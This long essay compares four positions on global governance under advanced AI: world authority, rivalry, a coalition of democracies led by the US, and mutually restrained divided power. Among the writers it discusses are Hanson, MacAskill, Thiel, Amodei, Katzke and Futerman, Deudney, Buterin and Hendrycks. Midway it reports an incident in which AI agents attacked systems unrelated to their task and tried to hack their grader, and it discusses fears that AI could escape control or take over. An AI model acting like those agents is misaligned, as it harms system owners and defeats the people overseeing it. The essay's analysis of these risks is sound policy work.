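In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that AGI could let the powerful fix their values indefinitely, since software can be copied exactly and need never die. Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, accuses him of mixing up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

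Hanson doubts MacAskill's takeover story, which he thinks depends on one AI system improving so quickly that it overtakes everyone else combined. He has long been sceptical that this will happen. He also argues that being immortal does not help anyone conquer the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing with one another, and that it does not keep values stable. Cities and nations can last almost indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and software changes and decays even though it can be copied for ever.

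He adds that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would eventually face competition from expanding alien civilisations, in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". If he is right about the aliens, the regime would not be literally permanent. But a billion years is thousands of times longer than our species has existed, and the aliens might destroy humanity rather than free it. Their arrival also wouldn't help the people who had lived under the regime before then.

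The more important disagreement is about remedies. MacAskill fears that unregulated competition would let the ideologies with the greatest military power suppress all the others. He therefore accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, locking in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. One of his examples is an international rule, modelled on antitrust law, against any country becoming too populous. His ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would be safe from disaster and could work out what is good before doing anything irreversible.

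Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collected proposed lengths for this period, ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to keep everyone waiting, or to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in its values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition, and he complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

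MacAskill and Hanson both want the world to keep a variety of values. MacAskill thinks variety needs a protector, while Hanson thinks the protector would be the main threat to it. Hanson has the stronger argument on one point, because a plan to prevent lock-in has to explain what would stop its own enforcer from causing it. But he does not show that variety would survive without protection. He accepts that competition may also produce convergence in the long run, though he expects this to take longer.

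Hanson's recent work makes his own position harder to defend. The Generalist's interview reports his view that today's single world culture is a historical anomaly. He was still developing his ideas about cultural drift in a September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. If countries can lose the benefits of variety by voluntarily copying one another, keeping them politically separate is not enough to ensure that at least one avoids a shared mistake.

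### Thiel's warning

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He has made his case in interviews with the Hoover Institution and the magazine *First Things*, in the co-written essay *Voyages to the End of the World* (October 2025), and in lectures in San Francisco and Rome (Ventureyra, 2026, *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?*).

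The political part of his argument is close to Caplan's scenario. People have good reason to fear nuclear war, engineered plagues and dangerous AI. A leader or movement that promised protection from all of these could win powers that no conqueror could seize by force, and people would gladly give up their independence. So a one-world state is most likely to come about through a promise of "peace and safety".

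That phrase comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where people say it just before sudden destruction overtakes them. In the theological part of the argument, the ruler who makes the promise is the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian tradition expects before the end of the world. Ventureyra thinks Thiel means this seriously, as a category for understanding modern politics. A reader who believes none of the theology can still accept that frightened people hand over power too easily, and that they may be least careful with rulers who seem kind.

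The theology becomes a problem when Thiel applies it to particular people. At the Aspen Ideas Festival he reportedly complained that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI helped the Chinese government, and suggested the pope might be a "tool of the Antichrist". It is hard to see what evidence could clear anyone of that charge. The political version has a similar weakness if people use it carelessly, because it makes everyone who warns of a catastrophe look suspect, including those who are right. Whether AI could kill everyone is a separate question from who would gain power if people believed it could.

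Critics also point to Thiel's business interests. Ventureyra, for example, associates him with military AI and surveillance infrastructure. This does not refute Thiel's argument, but it illustrates that national governments and private companies can build the tools of a police state without help from a world authority.

### The argument in steps

Without the theology, the case that these writers make between them runs roughly as follows:

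1. Fear of catastrophe could lead people to create or accept a world authority.
2. An authority able to prevent catastrophe everywhere would have, or would soon acquire, the power to control most other things.
3. Tyrannies and bad policies have usually ended because of competition from outside, or comparison with it.
4. A world authority would have no outside, so its tyranny or its mistakes could last for a very long time.
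5. A divided world is much less likely to end in lasting tyranny, and the extra catastrophes that it risks are not bad enough or likely enough to outweigh this.
6. So an entrenched world authority is a greater danger than unchecked rivalry.

Caplan's scenario begins with the world uniting out of fear, which has not happened so far. Fear of atomic war made world government popular in the 1940s but did not produce one. Caplan doubts that the world could unite without a third world war, because today's governments can agree on so little. If he is right, his scenario is rather unlikely, at least for now. That might change over a thousand years, for example after a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people.

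### Must a world authority be total?

The world federalists wanted a world government with limited powers, and the current campaigners against superintelligence want treaties and licences. Neither plan would abolish foreign countries. If an agency could inspect data centres everywhere and do nothing else, a Chinese official could still visit Sweden, and a dissident could still flee there. Dictators would still face Caplan's dilemma. His argument is therefore much stronger against a world state that controls schools, borders and the press than against a narrow agency.

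Defenders of the view reply that limited powers grow. An agency that can defeat any violator can also defeat anyone who tries to abolish it, and its leaders could ask for more powers in an emergency. This fear is reasonable, but the writers discussed here give too little support for their claim about how institutions develop. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It agrees that stable totalitarianism is a real danger of global unity and thinks some increase in cooperation is probably still worth it, but it is unsure how to make the trade-off.

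Even a world agency limited to one field would have no outside regulators to correct its mistakes in that field. In the late 1950s companies in West Germany and Britain began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative, but an American regulator refused to approve it, so most American children escaped the birth defects it caused. A single world regulator would have made the same choice for every country. Any global agency for AI would carry this risk, though its designers might reduce it by letting countries set stricter rules of their own.

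### Does competition correct mistakes?

Competition works well when a mistake mainly hurts the country that makes it and others can see the result, as with central planning. It works badly when the harm falls on others, as with carbon emissions, or when the mistake gives a country a military advantage. A regime with nuclear weapons and closed borders can also resist a great deal of outside pressure, as North Korea has.

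Having several independent powers gives no protection when one country's mistake can kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that any government has a 1% chance per century of doing something suicidal, and that the world has ten independent powers. If each can destroy only itself, the chance that all ten do so in the same century is almost nothing, and a single world government with the same 1% chance would be far more dangerous. But if any one of the ten can destroy the whole world, the risk is about 9.6% per century, nearly ten times the risk under a world government.

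So whether Hanson's argument holds depends on the technology available. It was right for most of history, when no state could have destroyed the others. It is much less clearly right for nuclear powers, and it would be wrong for an AI race in which any careless developer could release a system nobody can control.

The hardest case is one where individuals have the power to destroy civilisation. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) argues that almost any technology able to do something great can also do something horrible, depending on who uses it. An AI system that can work out how to save lives, for example, can also work out how to kill people. If one person could easily destroy civilisation, having two hundred independent governments would help only if every one of them successfully policed its own people.

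Hanson could reply that such a technology may never exist, and that a world government created to guard against it would be dangerous from the start. That is a good reason not to create the government early, but it would be a weak answer if the technology arrived.

### Would rivalry be safer from tyranny?

Every totalitarian regime in Caplan's history arose in a world of many competing states, and war helped several of them take power. The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia during the First World War, and the Chinese Communists won their civil war after Japan's invasion had weakened their opponents. At most, then, the record suggests that rivalry shortens tyrannies, sometimes through wars like the one that removed Hitler, which killed tens of millions of people.

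Rivalry can also end with a winner. In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill writes that conquest "may well be the most likely" way for one value system to become dominant. A conqueror's world state would probably be worse than one negotiated by countries, because nobody else would have had a say in its constitution. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes agreed with an audience worried about strong government that government has risks, but made the broader point that anarchy has them too.

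Caplan's side can answer that a conqueror has to defeat every rival, whereas a world authority created by consent would start with none. For most of history, coalitions have formed against would-be conquerors and usually stopped them. This is a good answer as long as power stays fairly evenly spread. If AI gave one state or company a decisive strategic advantage, refusing to create a world authority would no longer keep the world divided.

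## The view that a coalition of democracies should lead

Supporters of the third view expect AI to give somebody a decisive strategic advantage, and they want the winner to be a group of democracies. They think rivalry is unavoidable for now, because China would keep building AI if the democracies stopped, and nobody could force it to stop. They argue that an autocracy that pulled ahead might make its rule permanent at home and then extend it to the rest of the world, so the democracies should take the lead and bargain with everyone else from a position of strength. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported a simple version of this view from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

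Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has developed the argument in a series of essays since 2024. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, so he has a large financial interest in how governments treat AI. He has changed his mind about an important part of the plan.

### From winning the race to slowing it

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for building superintelligence quickly. He predicted that it would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He wanted the United States and its allies to build it first, and he hoped that American checks and balances would restrain its owners. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

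Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) was mostly about the good AI could do, but it included a similar plan. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests.

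*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) was much gloomier. Amodei wrote about a possible global totalitarian dictatorship and said "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He singled out China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and the best chance of overtaking the United States. Euronews (2026) quoted him as saying that denying China chips and chip-making tools was "perhaps the most important single action we can take". But he rejected even a substantial slowdown as "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

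In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones, and so on. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Members of the coalition he described would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, making life outside "less and less attractive" until, ideally, everyone had joined.

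This is close to Streit's plan for a union of democracies, with chips as the main inducement. Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. But if the whole world joined, and the coalition controlled the supply of the most important source of power, it would effectively be a world authority on AI. A government it expelled could not get chips elsewhere.

By September Amodei wanted to slow AI development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar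 swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers could now use the time well.

His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
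2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Fear of China still limited how much of a slowdown Amodei would support. In a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

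In 2024, the purpose of the lead was to win. By September 2026, it was also to give the democracies time to work on safety, and the lead may be too short for that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If the lead is six months, his own rule allows the democracies six months of that extra time, and the rest has to come from an agreement with China. It is also hard to say how long the lead is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model while another has more AI in its factories, and that a lead in September could vanish in October.

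The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, did not resolve this. It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China.

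### What strength could buy

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also proposes extending America's lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and to give America more leverage in negotiations.

A deal is difficult to reach because the weaker side has to want it too. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which means asking China to slow down while it is behind and to stay behind. China's foreign ministry dismissed his September proposal as "fearmongering", though Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position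 may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Strength is useful in a negotiation only if the stronger side is prepared to give some of it up. Supporters of the coalition have said much more about how to gain a lead than about what they would want in return for giving up part of it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman wrote the strongest reply to this view in December 2024. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if these two assumptions behind the race are true, a state would have to get past three barriers to win it, and each is dangerous enough to make racing a mistake.

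The first barrier is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

- The rivals have not noticed what is at stake. But then there is no race to win.
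- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved.
- The rivals think they can win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the research, the expensive lead disappears, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

This is a good argument against assuming that a lead brings safety, but it doesn't show that war is likely. A limited strike on America to prevent a danger that might never arrive would immediately risk nuclear retaliation. Leaders might prefer to wait, especially if AI improved steadily and no month looked like the last chance. Still, the risk doesn't depend on a sprint. Bauschard warns that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report that suggested Beijing might respond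 by moving against Taiwan.

The second barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every army on Earth would by definition be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped, though they do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They also argue that a lead becomes decisive only if capabilities jump very quickly, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene, and that such a jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Amodei's June essay suggests another route to a decisive lead, in which one side stays three years ahead. Katzke and Futerman think this less likely, because rivals would see it coming and gradual advances tend to spread across borders.

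Amodei conceded much of this point in September, when he wrote that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He answers that Chinese companies would run the same risk if they were ahead. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about this risk, and that American companies have hardly been "carefully preventing" it. But Amodei's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a less careful developer might take the lead if the democracies slowed down alone.

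The third barrier is the concentration of power inside the winning state. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over foreigners. A coup would become far easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. A race makes this worse because the project must be quick and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight. This barrier weakens the case for a coalition more than the other two do, because the reason for preferring an American victory to a Chinese one was that America is a democracy.

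### Does the conclusion follow?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs, which for one of the two states should be as follows. (The paper's own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and contradict the text.)

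| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the rival holds back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that far-from-perfect inspections could still make an agreement work.

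But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table, holding back alone is just one point worse than a race. Someone who fears a permanent world dictatorship would rate holding back alone much lower. If it is worth −100, a state should hold back only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will. A race might also end in such a dictatorship, so perhaps mutual racing should be worth −50, but the threshold is then still about 86%. And if a state values winning alone at more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the state should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

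They give a similar example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. They admit that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. The example leaves out war and the concentration of power, which could easily add another ten points to the risk of going ahead. An agreement that cut China's chance of building superintelligence to below 10% would also reverse the answer.

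So their argument supports seeking a verified agreement and shows that racing is much more dangerous than Aschenbrenner allowed, but it does not show that a state should hold back without an agreement. They were also optimistic about inspection because they expected a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to play no part in the ordinary economy. Arms control tends to work under those conditions. If companies reach superintelligence by letting their commercial models improve themselves, inspectors will find it much harder to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

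They argued against a sprint, and they note that a country can seek a general lead in technology without one. Amodei's current plan is closer to seeking a general lead, so the second barrier applies less strongly to it. The first and third barriers still apply to any lead large enough to dominate other countries.

### Autocratic is not the same as aggressive

An essay in Current Affairs objects that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, whereas foreigners should worry about whether it is aggressive. Amodei admits that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The essay also accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then arms in response. It describes the country he wants to strengthen as the owner of "the world's most lethal military machine" and notes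 that it had recently invaded another state.

Amodei could reply that his argument is about what a Chinese lead would make possible. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says Chinese projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Intentions can change with a new leader, and if the advantage were permanent, every future leader would have it. This is a reasonable answer, but Chinese officials could make the same argument against an American lead, since they have no better guarantee of what American presidents will want in thirty years. To justify a lead for the democracies in particular, Amodei has to show that they would use it better, which brings back the question of what would restrain them.

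### A leading company setting the pace

A leading company may benefit if everyone agrees to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's fears are genuine, but observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the proposals all happen to help the company. The measures against China could help it too. Amodei wants to crack down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers), which Shultz calls a commercial concern presented as national security.

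Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who are paid a fraction of what the staff around them earn will end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

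Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators compulsory, which partly answers this objection. He has also named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, which would be surprising if his only aim were to protect one. His interests are a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but they have little bearing on whether China would overtake the democracies if only the democracies slowed down. Anthropic's rivals and critics can check that for themselves.

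### Limits on the democracies

Amodei accepts that democracies could become what they are fighting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of his January essay was that they use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He was worried about autonomous weapons because they leave too few "fingers on the button". In June Amodei proposed specific limits:

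- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human officers, perhaps with a judge or legal panel holding an off switch.
- Governments should never use fully autonomous weapons against their own people.
- The law should stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for domestic surveillance.
- Anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

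The first of these is close to what Katzke and Futerman ask for. They want an AI system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. If this worked, it would restore one of the oldest checks on a would-be dictator, the possibility that subordinates will refuse to obey.

These are mostly proposals for laws, though, and a leader who controlled the most powerful AI might be able to ignore them. The laws would need to be in place before the decisive lead arrived, while courts and legislatures could still enforce them, but a government that believes it is in a race has a strong motive to put them off. The coalition is supposed to provide a further check, since members would have to reject AI-powered repression. That check might work against a small member, but it would be much harder to use against the United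 States, whose companies own most of the computing power the other members would depend on.

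## The view that power should stay divided but mutually restrained

The last of the four positions is that no state, company or coalition should become strong enough to ignore the others. Its supporters agree with Bostrom that unrestrained rivals may destroy one another, and with Caplan that a world state might be impossible to remove. They want separate powers to survive but restrain each other through shared institutions, better defences or threats.

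### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, set out the theory behind this position in *Bounding Power* (2007), which revives an old republican idea of security. In Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, he defines republics as associations in which the people are sovereign and power, especially violent power, has limits. These limits have to guard against both anarchy, where nobody stands above the parties and so neighbours can kill one another, and hierarchy, where the ruler can kill anyone. Deudney's earlier article *The Philadelphian system* (1995) quotes John Locke's opinion that it is much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men.

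In this theory, how much union people need depends on how easily they can destroy each other. *The Long View* explains in a review of the book that Deudney uses "first anarchy" for a condition in which everyone is intolerably exposed to everyone else. People escape it by forming states, which then live in a "second anarchy" with one another. For most of history, the second anarchy was bearable because armies were slow and weapons weak, so towns a month's march apart could do without a common government. Nuclear powers can ruin each other within an hour, which on Deudney's account puts them back in the first anarchy, along with everyone else who would suffer from their war.

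In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) concluded that the world should expect either a catastrophic war or some form of world government. The form he has in mind is "negarchy", an alternative to both anarchy and a world state that creates order through mutual restraint. The parties can stop one another from doing certain things, but none can command the rest. For example, states might give a global agency part of their nuclear launch codes, which it would release only under agreed conditions. The agency could prevent a launch but not order one. Wendt also expects anarchy to end, but in the kind of world state Deudney wants to avoid.

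### The American union before the Civil War

Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The newly independent states feared foreign powers, war with each other and revolt at home. When debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays in 1786, the militia refused to put them down. A strong central army could have dealt with all three dangers, but it could also have made its commander a despot.

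The Constitution created a federal government and left most of the armed men outside its control. In Federalist No. 46, James Madison estimated that the country could support a regular army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that state militias of nearly half a million would oppose it. Each state had an equal vote in the Senate, and the branches of government could block one another. *The Philadelphian system* describes the union as neither a real state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of states, because its members had too little independence.

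The US constitutional settlement of 1787 lasted 74 years and ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Every new territory threatened the balance between the slave states and the free ones, and the constitutional restraints could not keep that dispute from becoming a war. AI could shift the balance between countries much faster than westward settlement did. The restraints also protected slaveholders, because the same provisions that kept the federal government from dominating the states kept it from freeing nearly four million slaves. If the fear is permanent tyranny, this is a serious weakness, because a system that stops powers from conquering each other may also stop them from rescuing each other's subjects.

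Others doubt that the example would transfer to the world at all. Marquis and Coyne reject the idea in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford favours a world federation, but in *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) he cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's objection that the Americans were already a community before they had a common state, whereas humanity is not one.

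Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, asked how the world could reach such a union without the violence and hierarchy that it is meant to prevent. Deudney gives a partial answer. States used to grow by conquest or by uniting against an outside enemy, but he thinks neither can now produce a world state. Nuclear weapons make countries easier to destroy but harder to conquer, and there is nobody outside the Earth to unite against. That leaves arms control, which would gradually become more binding.

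Enemies have, to some extent, restrained each other without a higher authority forcing them to. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) lists the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and the American and Soviet treaties that led to large cuts. But much of this has broken down since about 2000, and he blames governments for not maintaining it. He once hoped that the shock of a nuclear weapon being used would bring about reform, but he is now less confident, because the shock might only start another arms race.

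### Why expansion into space could bring back hierarchy

Hanson wants independent settlements in space because they could provide the rivals that a world government would lack. Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) argues nearly the opposite, that large-scale expansion into space would probably give the Earth a very hierarchical government. He bases this on his account of how states form.

First, space could make world rule by conquest possible again. Deudney argues that a state with enough weapons in orbit to attack every other country from above would in effect rule the world, whatever its legal status. Huge peaceful structures, such as those proposed for supplying energy from orbit, would have similar military potential, and he doubts that governments would leave it unused. Second, space colonies could become the outside enemy that the world has lacked, and Earth would have to unite to defend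 itself against them. He expects the colonies to be "micro-totalitarian" more often than free. He also compares cheaper access to orbit with cheaper uranium enrichment.

The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* objects that asteroids, which play a large part in Deudney's scenarios, are poor weapons because they are much harder to aim than nuclear missiles. It adds that North and South Korea faced similar threats and only one became totalitarian, so an outside threat does not by itself determine whether a state becomes totalitarian. Its main complaint is that Deudney never compares the risks of expanding into space with those of staying on one planet, where a single disaster could kill everyone. The article also argues that the threat of attack from orbit disappears if one entity controls both the Earth and the space around it, but that entity would be the world government Deudney fears.

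Crawford argues that the real danger is anarchy, which people have to overcome on Earth anyway, and that federal institutions could then govern space too. In a passage that Crawford quotes, Deudney replies that if people cannot restrain each other on Earth, where conditions are favourable, they are even less likely to manage it in space. Both could be right, in which case the institutions would need to come before the colonies. Deudney argues persuasively that settlements would not automatically preserve freedom, but Hanson's hope is still reasonable if some of them are too distant or too well defended for anyone to rule.

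### Defences that do not need a central authority

Institutions of the kind Deudney wants could take decades to build. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, would rather change the technology. He wants protective technologies to advance faster than harmful ones, and technologies that spread power to advance faster than those that concentrate it. He introduced this idea, which he calls "d/acc", in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" and discussed the essay in an interview with 80,000 Hours. "Acc" is short for acceleration, and according to Unchained, the *d* can mean defensive, decentralised or differential.

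Buterin includes the second condition because a castle is also defensive, but it protects the lord and makes the peasants depend on him. In an update, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), he again asked for decentralised, democratic defence. He compares what he wants to Switzerland and to Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia whose peoples long lived almost without states.

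His examples of progress suggest which threats he thinks this approach can reduce:

- Open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air help against pandemics, including engineered ones.
- Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts, helps against deception, and so do prediction markets.
- Cryptographic proofs let people show that they hold a valid identity document without revealing everything on it, which makes some surveillance unnecessary.

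Pandemics are the best case for d/acc. Bostrom's surveillance system has to find the one person in millions who is making a plague, whereas clean air works against a plague no matter who made it. Clean air also doesn't have to stop every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections will make the outbreak shrink. But for a disease as contagious as measles, where each person would infect about 15 others, the measures would have to prevent more than 93% of infections. A government can also install air filters without asking any other government to submit to inspection.

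So d/acc needs defence to be feasible, at a price people will pay. Defence against nuclear explosions mostly isn't, and air filters and vaccines would not help against Bostrom's home-made bomb. Conventional war is harder to classify. Buterin has pointed to Ukraine, which destroyed a large part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with hardly any navy. Yet he is wary of military work, because people who develop a weapon for a war they support may see it used in one they don't. Huemer's point about technology also applies here, since research that helps people design a vaccine may help others design a virus.

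The other difficulty is that superintelligence might arrive before better defences do, and filters and vaccines do little against one that nobody controls. Buterin accepted in 2025 that d/acc would not be enough if superintelligence were only a few years away. Coinlive reports that he added to his plan legal liability for the people who build, supply and use AI, and a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. The pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. In one version, the chips would need regular approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover either every machine or none, so none of the bodies could keep its friends' machines running while stopping their rivals'.

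This would be a narrow world authority that could only withhold permission. Buterin's plan began as an alternative to central control but came to include some in case defence fails. That concession is reasonable, and it suggests that d/acc can reduce the number of dangers that need a common authority, but not to zero.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If nobody can defend against superintelligence, states might still deter each other from trying to monopolise it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The paper is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

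The argument starts from Katzke and Futerman's warning that rivals may attack a project that could leave them helpless, which they gave as a reason not to race. Amadori and colleagues quote the strategy's comparison of a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Rivals would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the superintelligence, so they have a reason to disable the project whether or not they expect the developer to keep control. They would first try covert interference and, if that failed, open attack. A government that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance.

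Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rough form of this deterrence to arise without any agreement, because AI projects are vulnerable to disruption. They want governments to make it more stable by warning each other how they would respond, making projects easier to monitor and perhaps installing off-switches under joint control. States could then develop AI at a similar pace.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading about timing. A country whose submarines survive an attack can retaliate afterwards, so it can wait until it is sure. MAIM works only if rivals act before the project succeeds, so they must see success coming, have time to decide, and still be able to stop the project.

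A bid for dominance may be hard to detect in advance. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme of around 40,000 people after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and Western intelligence badly underestimated its size. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but developers can spread work across several sites, and chips may become less of a bottleneck, as Miotti expects. False alarms are also a danger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year of a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 73% of their alarms would then be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making such a bid.

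More visibility can also increase danger. Deudney notes that nuclear stability has depended on submarines that nobody could find. In 2016 he saw signs that better computing and underwater drones were making the oceans transparent. Technology that helps rivals watch each other's AI projects could therefore weaken the nuclear deterrence that keeps their disputes from turning into war.

MAIM would fail if one side suddenly pulled ahead. Amadori and colleagues explain that people who expect this to happen believe the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI systems do most AI research, until even a small head start becomes impossible to overcome. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. A rival that waited until it was certain of the lead might act too late. MAIM works better if progress is slow, but then no single step looks alarming enough to justify an attack.

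Supporters reply that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds, and that a deliberately vague warning leaves leaders free to respond in proportion. They also expect states to start with mild measures, which would give the other side several chances to explain itself or stop. This is plausible if the crisis lasts for months, but much less so if it lasts for days and leaders believe the loser will never get another chance.

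### Sharing the power to stop

MAIM also does not address the race to hand decisions over to AI. Even if two countries had equally capable AI, the one that let it run more of its army and industry might pull ahead, so both would be tempted to take people out of important decisions. Proposals for multi-sovereign deterrence try to remove that temptation by combining MAIM with an international organisation.

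In one version, the organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing power at a few monitored sites, develop AI there and share the results. It would also monitor how members used the AI. A vote by perhaps 30% of members could shut the work down without the organisation's consent. At that threshold, any six of 20 members could stop a project that the other 14 wanted to protect. States would keep some means of intervening on their own as a last resort, in case someone took control of the organisation.

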